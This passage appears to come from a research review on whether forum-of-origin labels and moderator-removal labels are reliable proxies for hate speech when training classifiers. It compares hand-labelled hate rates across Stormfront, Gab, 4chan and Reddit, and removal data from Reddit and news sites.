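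These figures are weaker evidence about single comments than they seem, because Khalid and Srinivasan classified documents that each combined all of a forum's comments from one month. A month of comments is enough to average sentence length or use of the past tense reliably, but a ten-word comment is too short. The study shows that a program can detect a forum's house style, but not how much a classifier of single comments relies on it.

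Saleem and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and very common words such as "the" before training, so their classifiers couldn't use many of the features that Khalid and Srinivasan measured. The poor transfer between targets also suggests that style was not the main clue. If the classifiers had learned a rude manner common to hateful forums, the one trained on CoonTown should have done better on FatPeopleHate. The classifiers probably relied mostly on words connected with a particular target, some hateful and some just typical of the forum. Modern language models can also use punctuation and word order, so they are at greater risk of learning a forum's house style.

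### Comparing a post with nine communities

In *The bag of communities*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2017) measured how similar a new post was to the posts in each of nine communities on 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter, and used the similarities to predict whether the post was abusive. According to Georgia Tech, where the team worked, five of the communities were full of abuse and four were supportive, including MetaFilter, a discussion site with strict moderators. A post that resembles 4chan more than MetaFilter is more likely to be abusive.

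The researchers tested the method on a large online community that was not one of the nine. Without any training examples from that community, it was right about 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.18% after they also trained it on 100,000 posts that the community's moderators had already judged. Both versions beat classifiers trained only on the community's own posts.

The test used removal labels, which record moderators' decisions, so the 91.18% accuracy measures how often the method predicted those decisions, not how often it was right about abuse. Chandrasekharan told Georgia Tech that the system could learn which comments get moderated and how much a particular site tolerates. This is useful to a site that wants to reduce its moderators' work. The improvement from 75% also came from the site's own removal labels, not from the nine communities. Data from those communities provided a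 usable first version for a site with no records of its own, and some extra accuracy for a site that had them.

A classifier can also use the name of the forum when it labels a post. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022), this raised accuracy from 88.6% to at most 89.3%.

### Forum text without forum labels

Text from hateful forums can improve a detector even if nobody uses the forum as a label. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) started with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google had trained BERT to fill in missing words, mostly in books and Wikipedia articles, where insults are rare. Caselli and colleagues continued this training on nearly 1.5 million comments from forums that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content. For the missing word in "Women are ...", the original BERT's top prediction was "excluded",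 while HateBERT's top three were all insults.

The comments in this step have no labels. If a member of a banned forum asks about the weather, the model learns a little about how people phrase such questions, but it isn't trained to classify the question as hateful. In a second step, the researchers train the model on tweets that people have read and labelled. A harmless comment from a hateful forum therefore does much less damage here than when comments are labelled by forum.

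Caselli and colleagues applied this second step to both models and tested them on three hand-labelled datasets. The scores are F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes.

| Hand-labelled test | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Abusive tweets | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Hate against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

The gain on offensive tweets is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model, but the other two gains are clearer. When the researchers trained the models on one dataset and tested them on another, HateBERT was slightly better in four of the six combinations. It was worse in the other two, where the training data covered only hate against migrants and women.

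It isn't clear that the gains came from the hate in the banned forums. About 98% of the comments came from FatPeopleHate, so HateBERT's extra training included very little about migrants, yet it improved on a test that was half about them. Only 17% of the comments contained a word from the researchers' list of offensive terms. The extra training may have helped mainly because it used examples of how people write on social media. The researchers didn't report results for a third model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary Reddit comments, which would have tested this. They acknowledged the bias towards FatPeopleHate and were collecting more comments from other banned forums to correct it.

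### Tests on hand labels

Merenda, Zaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Source-driven Representations for Hate Speech Detection*, used the same kind of text in both ways. They collected over a million comments from 14 Italian Facebook pages where they expected a lot of hate. Some pages promoted hate, while others, such as feminist and LGBT pages, were likely to attract it.

Merenda and colleagues first trained a classifier on 100,000 comments, labelling those from the hate-rich pages hateful and those from a news agency's page harmless. Its average F1 on hand-labelled comments and tweets was 0.464, compared with 0.807 for a classifier trained on only 3,600 hand-labelled examples. The first classifier did worse than tossing a coin for each text, which would score about 0.49, though it did better than labelling everything harmless, which scores 0.383, as Merenda and colleagues noted. Of the texts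 it flagged, 38% were hateful, about the same as the 39% in the whole dataset.

They then used the comments without labels to build *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings did help a neural network trained on hand labels, which scored 0.786 with embeddings from the Facebook comments and 0.760 with embeddings from Italian Wikipedia, a collection almost 25 times larger. The advantage disappeared in a simpler classifier that also used exact words and letter sequences (0.807 and 0.806).

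The hand-labelled examples had an advantage in this comparison because they came from the same dataset as the test data. When Merenda and colleagues instead added 990 hand-labelled tweets from a different dataset, the score dropped from 0.807 to 0.777. Adding 1,000 comments labelled by page lowered it only to 0.792. Adding examples that were hand-labelled for another purpose, under different instructions, can therefore be worse than adding no data.

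Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) got much better results from source labels in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*. They gathered 4.3 million posts from white supremacist forums, chats, Twitter accounts and books, dropped very short posts, and used a program to sort the rest into 30 topics. One researcher read 20 posts from each topic, and the team kept the six topics whose posts most often expressed white supremacist ideology. After sampling, they had 118,842 posts to label as white supremacist.

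They chose harmless examples of the same kinds as the hateful ones and, where they could, from the same years. They matched forum posts with posts from Reddit's forums on politics and Europe, news articles with ordinary American news, and chats with other chats. They also added texts by anti-racist groups, so that the classifier would see friendly mentions of minorities. These choices make it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising a topic, a platform or a period.

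The table gives AUC on hand-labelled test sets. The classifiers with hand labels had trained on other datasets than the one in the test.

| Test set | Hand labels only | Source labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that annotators found hard to judge | 0.552 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Posts from 4chan, 8chan and a pro-Trump Reddit forum | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Tweets from a study of the 2016 US election | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.889 |
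| Quotations from printed and other offline propaganda | 0.685 | 0.851 | 0.892 |

Classifiers trained on source labels did better than those trained on hand labels on all four tests, and combining the two kinds of label was best on three. The difference was smaller when training and test data came from the same hand-labelled datasets, where the average AUC was 0.814 for hand labels, 0.832 for source labels and 0.860 for both. Yoder and colleagues had about 366,000 source-labelled posts and only about 11,500 hand-labelled ones, so they were comparing realistic amounts of each kind of data, not two sets of labels for the same text. The source-labelled posts also included many from 4chan and Twitter, so only the propaganda quotations tested the classifiers on an entirely new kind of source.

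The careful choice of examples is probably one of several reasons for the difference from the Italian study. Yoder and colleagues were looking for an ideology, and they counted praise for Nazism even if it attacked nobody. Where a post appeared is better evidence of its ideology than of whether it abuses someone. They also used a neural network that Merenda and colleagues didn't have in 2018.

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a language model from 2025 or 2026. Recent work tends to use language models as its source of cheap data instead. *PersonaHate* (2026) trains detectors on roughly 67,000 synthetic posts about 34 target groups, and *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) combines labels from a language model with a limited number from people.

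A newer model would probably do somewhat better with forum labels. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compared several models on hand-labelled posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. A simple word-weighting model, similar to those Saleem and colleagues used, classified 89.7% of posts correctly, and OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b classified 93.2% correctly. But a stronger model is also likely to be better at working out which forum a comment came from, so if it scored higher than 81% on CoonTown's forum labels, only hand labels could show whether it was better at recognising hate.

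## How often does a forum's label match its individual posts?

When people read posts from places known for hate, they usually judge between 9% and 34% of them hateful. A forum label marks every post in the forum as hateful, so its precision is the share of posts that are hateful, and on these figures most are not. The share varies a lot with what the readers counted as hate and how the researchers chose the posts.

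### What readers found

De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, studied Stormfront, the largest online community of white nationalists. They drew posts from 2002 to 2017 evenly across 22 sub-forums and their users, and split them into sentences. Annotators marked a sentence as hate speech only if it deliberately attacked a specific group of people because of the group's identity. Of 9,916 sentences, 11.3% met this definition. A request for Nazi speeches to download did not count because it attacks nobody, and a user's remark that he had long hated the comedian Chris Rock did not count because Rock is an individual.

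Gab is a social network popular with the far right. For *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022), at least three annotators read each of 27,665 Gab posts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) summarises their definition of hate as language that dehumanises or derogates people, attacks human dignity, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes the posts as a random sample and reports that 2,027 of the 24,353 used for training, or 8.3%, were hateful. Including the test set, where hate was more common, raises the share to 9.2%. *DeL-haTE* (2020) reports a random sample of 1,465 Gab posts, of which annotators labelled 11.2% as hate.

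The highest shares of hateful comments come from political message boards. In April 2019, researchers collected comments from r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and from the "politically incorrect" boards of 4chan and 8chan, both called /pol/. Two coders read 2,000 random comments from each board. They counted both explicit hate (threats of violence and insults based on group characteristics) and implicit hate (such as negative stereotypes, conspiracy theories about a group and praise for Nazism). After dropping spam, they found hate in 13.8% of comments on r/The_Donald, 24.0% on 4chan and 34.4% on 8chan.

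An existing classifier produced a much lower figure for the same 4chan board. In *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025) ran it on posts they had collected since May 2024, and it flagged 11.2% of them.

| Posts from | Sample | Number | Hateful share (precision of a forum label) | Wrong labels for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
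| Stormfront | Sentences, spread over sub-forums and users | 9,916 | 11.3% | 7.9 |
| Gab, Gab Hate Corpus | Random posts, in training and test sets | 25,939 | 9.2% | 9.8 |
| Gab, *DeL-haTE* | Random posts | 1,465 | 11.2% | 7.9 |
| r/The_Donald | Random comments | 1,998 | 13.8% | 6.3 |
| 4chan /pol/, 2019 | Random comments | 1,992 | 24.0% | 3.2 |
| 8chan /pol/ | Random comments | 1,991 | 34.4% | 1.9 |
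| 4chan /pol/, 2024 | All usable posts, classifier's count | About 473,000 | 11.2% flagged | Unknown without hand labels |

These shares cast doubt on whether the CoonTown classifier of Saleem and colleagues reached 81% accuracy by detecting hate alone. If CoonTown had the same share of hateful posts as 8chan, a classifier that detected only hate would reach about 67% at most. CoonTown existed to attack one group, so it may well have been more hateful than 8chan, but its share of hateful posts would have to be nearly twice 8chan's for such a classifier to reach 81%.

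Under the conditions of the two-forum model, labels this imprecise can still train a classifier that ranks posts correctly. But in a test set built from them, most of the posts labelled hateful are not hateful.

### Why the shares differ

How often a forum's label matches its posts probably depends most on how the label is defined. De Gibert and colleagues wrote that almost every comment on Stormfront contains some racism or hint of hate, but only about one sentence in nine met their definition of hate speech. A Stormfront label is therefore a poor guide to whether a sentence attacks a group, but probably a good guide to whether its author holds racist views. This fits with Yoder and colleagues' success in using source labels to find white supremacist ideology.

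The message board figures would also be lower under a narrower definition of hate speech. Counting only explicit hate lowers the share from 34.4% to 19.7% on 8chan, from 24.0% to 16.5% on 4chan, and from 13.8% to 5.0% on r/The_Donald. The coders also included hostility towards political opponents, which many definitions leave out.

A broader definition raises the forum label's precision. The annotators for *DeL-haTE* called a further 22.1% of Gab posts offensive but not hateful, so using the forum label to detect offensive language in general would give a precision of 33%, three times as high as for hate speech alone. In *AbuseAnalyzer* (2020), annotators labelled 4,120 of 7,601 Gab posts (54%) as abusive. Without the mildest grade of abuse, "biased attitude", the share would be 30%. The 54% is not an estimate for Gab as a whole, but the drop shows how much the share depends on the definition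 of abuse.

The Stormfront figure also looks low because it counts sentences. A post is hateful if any sentence in it is, so the share of hateful posts can be higher. De Gibert and colleagues labelled about 5,000 posts with roughly two sentences each. If each of the 1,119 hateful sentences came from a different post, about 22% of posts would be hateful. The annotators also marked 168 sentences that were hateful only in combination with a neighbour, which could add at most 84 posts and raise the share to about 24%. The true share is probably lower, because some posts probably contain more than one hateful sentence.

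Sampling can change the result even when the annotators and the definition stay the same. For their test set, Kennedy and colleagues drew Gab posts by the type of group they targeted, such as an ethnic or religious group, instead of purely at random. Hate made up 23.5% of that set, compared with 8.3% of the training posts. Searching for slurs would also raise the share, and treating the result as the forum's hate rate would greatly overstate how often the forum's label matches its posts. The even spread of the Stormfront sample has a less obvious effect, since it gives quiet sub-forums and occasional users more weight than a random sample of posts would.

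Readers can also miss hate if they don't see enough of the conversation. The Stormfront annotators saw the whole post and could call up earlier posts in the thread. They did so for only 8.0% of the harmless sentences but 22.7% of the hateful ones, usually to look into unfamiliar slang or find out whom an insult was aimed at. If they had been unable to look and had marked all those hateful sentences as harmless, the share of sentences labelled hateful would have been 8.7% instead of 11.3%. On 4chan and 8chan, where people often post pictures, the coders read only the text, so they would have missed a hateful picture with an innocent caption.

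Even with context, the Stormfront annotators' average kappa was only 0.63. They disagreed, for instance, about insults to an individual that mentioned the person's skin colour, which some read as an attack on the whole group. The message-board coders agreed much more closely, scoring 0.83 or higher on a similar measure for every category.

### The label is worse on some topics

A single figure for a forum doesn't show how much its conversations differ. The researchers who studied the three message boards also used a program to sort the comments by topic. Of the 429 comments in a group about Jews and Muslims, 59.4% were hateful, compared with 7.8% of the 474 in a group about food, vitamins and hormones. Labelling all these comments hateful because of where they were posted would be wrong for about two in five of the first group and more than nine in ten of the second.

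De Gibert and colleagues found the same pattern on Stormfront, with more hate in sub-forums on news, politics and philosophy than in those on homeschooling, youth and social gatherings. As with the visa question, a classifier trained on the forum's label may mistake subjects such as homeschooling for signs of hate.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by labelling sub-forums or topics instead of whole sites, as Yoder and colleagues did when they kept only six of their 30 topics. This would not help much with the comments about Jews and Muslims, because the hateful and harmless comments share a subject.

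Lists of banned forums need checking because Reddit has banned some forums for reasons unrelated to hate, such as black-market trading. For *The Peripatetic Hater*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) gathered lists of hateful and banned Reddit forums from earlier research and from a forum that campaigns against hate. One of the researchers then read ten comments and ten opening posts from each forum and removed the forums that clearly didn't belong, which left 168.

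### When a program does the counting

A classifier can cover hundreds of thousands of posts, but the share it flags is not the share that is hateful. It misses some hateful posts and flags some harmless ones, and the two errors cancel out only by luck:

share flagged = recall × hateful share + false alarm rate × harmless share

The 11.2% that Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues report for 4chan could come from a board where 24% of posts are hateful, as the coders found in 2019, or from one where only 8% are. In the first case, a classifier that catches 40% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 11% of all posts. In the second, a classifier that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would also flag about 11%. Only a hand-labelled sample from the board could show which case is correct.

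They had no such sample. Their classifier was trained on about 83,000 labelled tweets. In an earlier test it was right 94% of the time, but its average F1 across seven categories was only 0.575, so it was weak on some kinds of hate. On the 4chan posts, the researchers checked that it was confident and that it gave the same answer whenever it was given the same post, but a classifier can pass both checks and still be wrong. They acknowledged that it was not fully suited to the board's coded language, which suggests that it missed a good deal of hate. The board may also have changed between 2019 and 2024, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 24.0% and 11.2% to the classifier.

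Machine estimates vary even more on Gab. *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (2021) counted a post as hateful only if it scored above 0.8 for toxicity and above 0.5 for attacks on another commenter, and contained a word from a list of hate terms. Just 0.12% of Gab posts met all three conditions, while the share that annotators found in the Gab Hate Corpus was more than 70 times as large. These conditions select open, personal abuse, so they miss a post that calmly calls for expelling a minority. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018) used only a toxicity score and found that 2.4% of the Gab posts it tested scored above 0.9.

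Hickey and colleagues compared a classifier's counts of each type of hate with counts by three human annotators, who labelled ten comments and ten opening posts from each of 25 hateful forums. On average, the classifier's counts explained about half of the variation between forums in the human counts (R² = 0.49). Choosing cut-offs to fit these 25 forums raised this to 0.77, but the researchers warned that the better fit might not carry over to the other forums. The classifier also had a high rate of false alarms for some types of hate, especially misogyny, so the researchers used its scores to compare forums with each other, not to estimate how much hate each one contained.

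### Hateful posts in ordinary forums

Labelling by forum marks an openly racist comment in a gardening forum as harmless, because nobody has looked at the comment itself. Moderators of ordinary forums don't catch every such comment, so some end up in the training data.

Hateful comments are rare in ordinary text. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets are hateful. If ordinary forums are similar, a training set of 100,000 of their comments, all labelled harmless, would contain about 290 hateful ones. A training set of 100,000 comments from a forum like 4chan's /pol/, all labelled hateful, would contain 76,000 harmless ones.

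Ordinary forums are much larger in total, though, which lowers recall. Suppose a platform has 100,000 comments in hateful forums, at 4chan's rate, and ten million elsewhere, at Twitter's. The hateful forums then contain 24,000 hateful comments and the ordinary ones 29,000. Labelling by forum would identify only 45% of the platform's hateful comments, even if it covered every hateful forum.

The contrast can be weaker than this if the researcher picks the wrong "ordinary" forum. Words from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful terms, appeared in 12% of posts on 4chan's /pol/, 6.3% of posts on its sports board and 2.2% of a sample of tweets. Not every post with such a word is hateful, but 4chan's sports board is clearly a riskier source of harmless examples than a sports forum elsewhere.

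Labelling text by its source is safer when editors have checked it. Kennedy and colleagues tested their classifiers for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained words such as "Muslim" or "black", and reasonably assumed that none contained hate speech except in quotations. But newspaper prose is so unlike forum posts that a classifier trained on both could separate them by style alone.

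Labels that name a target have a related problem, because posts in a hateful forum don't all have the same target. Hickey and colleagues found that people who had posted in one hateful Reddit forum went on to join others at about twice the rate of similar users. Those who later joined a racist forum, for example, were more likely to have already used that forum's language in a misogynistic one. If a researcher labels every post in the misogynistic forum "hatred of women", some racist posts will have the wrong label.

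### Community membership and medical diagnosis

Researchers who try to detect mental illness from social media have used similar shortcuts. They treat people as ill if they are affiliated with a community concerned with an illness or say online that they have it. Ernala and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained classifiers on data labelled in these ways and then tested them on patients with a clinical diagnosis. The classifiers performed well on data labelled the same way, but poorly on the patients.

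Labelling people by the communities they join is a similar mistake to labelling posts by their forum. A community about an illness can also attract patients' relatives, nurses and campaigners, and many patients never join one.

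## Are the comments that moderators remove harmful?

Most comments that Reddit's moderators remove are probably not harmful. When researchers read a sample of removed comments, they found 28% of them offensive, compared with 20% of the comments that moderators had left up. A removal label has an advantage over a forum label because a person or program acted on the individual comment. But moderators enforce their forum's rules, many of which have nothing to do with harm. Removal is better evidence of abuse on at least one news site with professional moderators, though even there readers would have published most of the comments that the moderators blocked.

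### Saving comments before they disappear

Researchers have to copy a comment before moderators remove it, because the text is gone afterwards. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, did this on Reddit from May 2016 to March 2017. Their program saved comments from Reddit's public stream as people posted them. A day later, it looked up each comment by its ID. If the text read "[removed]", the program added its saved copy of the original to the dataset.

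Reddit shows "[removed]" if a moderator took the comment down and "[deleted]" if its author did. Chandrasekharan and colleagues confirmed this by talking to moderators and reading Reddit's source code. The distinction matters because people delete their own comments for reasons such as a typo or a change of mind. Tonneau and colleagues could not make this distinction for individual tweets.

The word "[removed]" doesn't show why a comment was removed or whether a person removed it. Many forums use AutoModerator, a program that moderators can set to act on any comment containing certain words. Some forums let it remove comments by itself, while others have a person check what it finds, and the researchers could not tell which removals a person had checked. Moderators who remove a comment often remove all the replies to it, including harmless ones, so the researchers dropped more than a million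 such replies from the 4.6 million removed comments they had collected. After also dropping non-English forums and those with few removals, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 forums.

The waiting time also affects the labels. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected comments for a week before checking which had gone. A comment that moderators removed on the third day would count as harmful under this method but harmless under the 24-hour one. The effect is probably small, since moderators deal with most violations within a day.

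### What Reddit's moderators object to

Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to know which reasons for removal were common to all of Reddit and which were local. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 forums, using its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments to predict whether that forum's moderators would have removed each one. They grouped forums whose classifiers agreed, and three annotators read typical comments from each group and worked out what was wrong with them.

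| Who enforces the norm | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all forums | 8 | Racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs; personal attacks; links to pornography; abuse or criticism of moderators |
| Some groups of forums | 21 | Jokes; personal anecdotes; links to Wikipedia; hostility towards Muslims and immigrants; comments that only say thanks |
| Single forums | 15 | School-level theories in a forum for science questions; movie references in a question-and-answer forum |

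The norms that nearly all forums share are mostly about abuse, so a comment that any forum would remove is quite likely to be harmful. Most of the other norms keep a conversation tidy or on topic. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that moderators remove comments that thank someone because they are noise to everyone except the two people talking.

Hostility towards immigrants is in the middle row. A norm against it emerged in only one group of three forums, which share videos, animated images and old photographs. The comment about the Mill Street bakery is consistent with this, since it contains no slur and breaks no rule in the forum where it was posted. A researcher who pools removals from many forums can therefore label the same contemptuous remark harmful in one forum and harmless in another.

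The table counts norms, not comments, so it doesn't show how many removals are for abuse. The norms are also based on predictions by classifiers whose average F1 was only 0.71 on test sets that were half removed comments. The annotators could not work out what was wrong with the comments in 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Some comments may have been recognizable as violations only in their original conversation, which the annotators didn't see.

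### How many removed comments are offensive?

Ye and colleagues came closer to an answer by reading some of the comments. They collected 1.8 million comments from 56 forums in English, German, Spanish and French over three weeks. Moderators removed 1.84% of them, though the rate ranged from zero to 21.74% across forums. The researchers then labelled 1,238 comments for offensiveness by hand, about 200 removed and 100 kept in each language.

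Of the removed comments, 71.9% were not offensive, and neither were 80.1% of the kept ones. The odds that a comment is offensive (the share that is, divided by the share that isn't) are therefore:

removed: 0.281 / 0.719 = 0.39

kept: 0.199 / 0.801 = 0.25

The odds that a comment is offensive are only about 1.6 times as high if moderators removed it. Since moderators leave up 98% of comments, a comment picked at random has about a 20% chance of being offensive, compared with 28% for a removed comment. The difference is small, though unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Labelling every removed comment as offensive would have a precision of 28%, about the same as a forum label for hate on 4chan's or 8chan's political boards. Hate is a narrower category than offensiveness, so the removal label performs worse than the similar precision implies.

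Many of the inoffensive comments criticised the forum or disagreed with its aims. In a forum for fans of the video game *Halo*, for instance, moderators removed a comment from someone disappointed with a *Halo* console. Ye and colleagues looked more closely at a stock market forum. Three annotators worked out which rule each of 145 removed comments had broken. Of the 111 comments the researchers kept, 36 (32%) were uncivil, 54 lacked context and 21 were spam or self-promotion. The uncivil share is close to the 28% in the larger sample.

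An inoffensive comment can still be harmful. One of the removed comments told a user to contact an account on Instagram for help. Ye and colleagues took this for self-promotion, but it could also be the start of a scam. Another suggested that vaccines had failed in South Africa. Removal may therefore be a somewhat better label for harm in a broad sense than for offensive language. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that 70% of rule violations on Reddit are of widely recognised kinds. But that figure includes spam as well as incivility and hate speech, so it doesn't contradict the 28%.

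### Can a detector of offensive language predict removals?

Ye and colleagues also tested how well detectors of offensive language could predict what moderators remove. One detector, which they had trained on tweets, had an average F1 of 0.79 on Reddit comments labelled by hand for offensiveness, but only 0.48 on removal labels. That drop exaggerates how much the two kinds of label differ, because removals are so rare that a program which removed nothing would score about 0.50 on this measure.

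AUC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how rare removals are. On English comments, the detector's AUC was 0.61. A classifier that Ye and colleagues trained on 1.3 million comments with removal labels reached 0.67, so neither predicted removals well.

With 28.1% of removed comments and 19.9% of kept ones offensive, even a perfect detector of offensiveness would score only 0.54 by the formula for AUC on contaminated labels (0.5 + (0.281 − 0.199) × 0.5). The real detector did better, perhaps because moderators are more likely to remove the worst of the offensive comments. The English forums may also differ from the four-language sample.

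To see where the two programs went wrong, the researchers ran both on 1,000 removed English comments.

| Which program flagged the comment | Share of removed comments |
|---|---|
| Both | 14.7% |
| Only the classifier trained on removals | 33.9% |
| Only the offensiveness detector | 3.7% |
| Neither | 47.7% |

The classifier trained on removals flagged many inoffensive comments that moderators had taken down, such as the one about vaccines. But almost half of the removed comments were flagged by neither program. One of these compared the sales of two games consoles, and nothing in its text suggests why a moderator removed it. Some of these removals may be mistakes, and others may make sense only to someone who knows the forum's rules or has read the rest of the conversation.

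### A classifier that is good at predicting removals

Kim and colleagues got a much higher score, an average AUC of 0.90 across 97 forums. They reused the 2.8 million removed comments from 2016 and 2017, added comments that had stayed up, and trained a separate copy of BERT for each forum. They compared these copies with a single copy of BERT trained on pooled removals from 60 forums, and with programs not trained on removals.

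| Program | AUC on removals |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained separately for each forum | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on 60 forums together without their names | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the forum's name | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the forum's written rules | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 2, given the forum's name | 0.41 |

An AUC of 0.90 shows that the classifiers could predict these labels, but it doesn't show that they could recognise harm. To reach 0.90, a program that responded only to harm would need the harmful share to be at least 80 percentage points higher among removed comments than among kept ones. In the sample that Ye and colleagues read, the gap for offensive comments was 8 points.

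Kim and colleagues also trained a version of their classifiers that scores single words and phrases, so they could see what the classifiers had learned. Direct insults to somebody's intelligence scored high in almost every forum. In a forum about fantasy football, phrases such as "should I use" also predicted removal, probably because the forum's rules restrict questions about a user's own team. In a forum about video games, the names of some games and companies predicted removal. The researchers read these comments and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising a company.

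ChatGPT did worse when given the forum's written rules than when given only the forum's name. The rules seem to be a poor description of what moderators do, at least in a form that a language model can apply.

Part of the 0.90 may also come from how Kim and colleagues built the dataset. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept ones come only from October and November 2016. A comment about Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 could appear only among the removed ones, so a classifier could label it correctly by recognising the event. This is the same problem as in the visa example, but with dates instead of forums. Ye and colleagues took both kinds of comment from the same three weeks, and their classifier for all English forums reached 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a similar classifier in Kim and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in other ways, including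 the forums they cover, so the dates may explain only some of the gap. Testing on kept comments from the full ten months would show how much the dates matter.

### Why the harm filter did so badly

Llama Guard 2 is a filter that Meta built to check what people ask chatbots and what chatbots reply. Its score of 0.41 is worse than guessing, and when Kim and colleagues gave it a definition of toxicity, the score fell to 0.35. They attribute the low scores to the difference between Reddit comments and the text the filter was made for. That difference probably explains why it flagged so few comments, since Meta had little reason to make it block off-topic jokes or ordinary rudeness. Its F1 of 0.18 implies that it caught only about one removed comment in ten.

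It is less clear that this explains an AUC below 0.5, which means that the filter usually rated a removed comment as *less* harmful than a kept one. Removed comments include some of the worst abuse on Reddit, and the detector that Ye and colleagues trained on tweets had an AUC of 0.61. The filter's scores may have been reversed somewhere in the calculation, in which case the true AUC would be 0.59, the same as ChatGPT's when it wasn't given the forum's name. Either way, the result is weak evidence about harm filters in general, and it doesn't show that removed comments are safer than kept ones.

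### The word "mod"

Removal labels can also teach a classifier to flag comments that merely mention moderators. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found that nearly all forums remove abuse and criticism of moderators. Kim and colleagues tested whether their classifiers could distinguish criticism from a neutral mention. They had language models write 50 comments that contained the word "mod" (short for "moderator") without blaming anyone. Of 60 forum classifiers, 16 predicted that moderators would remove all 50.

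The invented comments might have sounded unnatural, so the researchers also counted real ones. In 16% of forums, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". In 34% of forums, they had removed more than 80%.

These rates are higher than the true ones because Kim and colleagues built the dataset so that half of its comments were removed ones. They estimate that moderators remove about 5% of comments on Reddit. At that rate, 90% in the dataset corresponds to about 32% in the forum itself, and 80% to about 17%. Moderators in these forums therefore leave up most comments that mention moderators, but still remove such comments several times as often as others. A harm detector trained on these labels would rate a harmless comment like "Thanks to the mods for fixing the link" as more likely to be harmful because it mentions moderators.

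### Do professional moderators do better?

News sites often pay people to moderate readers' comments, and publishers can give researchers the blocked comments from their databases. The most informative dataset comes from the *Rheinische Post*, a large German newspaper. Its moderators check every comment before it appears, whereas a comment on Reddit can stay up just because no moderator noticed it.

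In *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues took all 7,141 blocked comments of up to 500 characters and a random sample of 77,859 published ones. For each comment, five crowdworkers judged whether it was fit to publish, and those who rejected it had to give a reason, such as racism, threats or insults. The table shows how often they agreed with the moderators and includes the Reddit sample for comparison.

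| What readers judged | Share of removed comments | Share of kept comments | Removal multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: offensive | 28.1% | 19.9% | 1.6 |
| *Rheinische Post*: rejected by at least one of five | 64.9% | 31.1% | 4.1 |
| *Rheinische Post*: rejected by at least two | 39.3% | 10.8% | 5.4 |
| *Rheinische Post*: rejected by at least three | 21.2% | 3.9% | 6.7 |

Removal is much better evidence of harm at the newspaper than on Reddit. It multiplies the odds that a majority of the five crowdworkers found a comment unacceptable by nearly seven. Yet the majority found only 21% of the blocked comments unacceptable, because it rejected few comments of any kind, and 35% of the blocked comments drew no objections at all. Even the 21% may overstate the abuse, since the crowdworkers could also reject a comment for advertising or for complaining about the moderation.

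The crowd's labels are not a reliable standard either. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.19, while kappa between the moderators and the crowd's majority is 0.21 on this dataset. Anyone who distrusts the moderators' labels because they conflict with the crowd's should therefore distrust a single crowdworker's labels too.

But some of the differences between the moderators' decisions and the crowd's were systematic. Ranking the comments by how many crowdworkers rejected them predicts the moderators' decisions with an AUC of 0.70. A version of BERT that Assenmacher and colleagues trained on those decisions reached 0.79 from the text alone. It had evidently learned something about the newspaper's moderation that the votes of five ordinary readers didn't reflect. This could be a house rule, a sensitive topic or a kind of abuse that untrained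 readers miss, but we can't tell which from the scores. The moderators' decisions were still harder to predict than the crowd's majority verdicts, for which the best classifier reached 0.91. Assenmacher and colleagues point out that moderators often know which users to watch, information that a classifier doesn't have when it sees only the text.

### Reading rejected comments again

Gazzetta, a Greek sports site, rejects a far larger share of comments than Reddit does. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) published 1.6 million of the site's comments, and its moderators had rejected about a third of them. The site sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events, so they could reject a comment that would have been acceptable a week earlier.

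Five annotators moderated 1,500 of the comments again to see what normal standards would produce. Gazzetta's moderators had rejected 432 of these (29%), while the annotators rejected 326 (22%). The annotators therefore accepted at least 106 of the 432 comments that the moderators had rejected, or about a quarter. The real number is probably higher, because the annotators probably also rejected some comments that the moderators had accepted.

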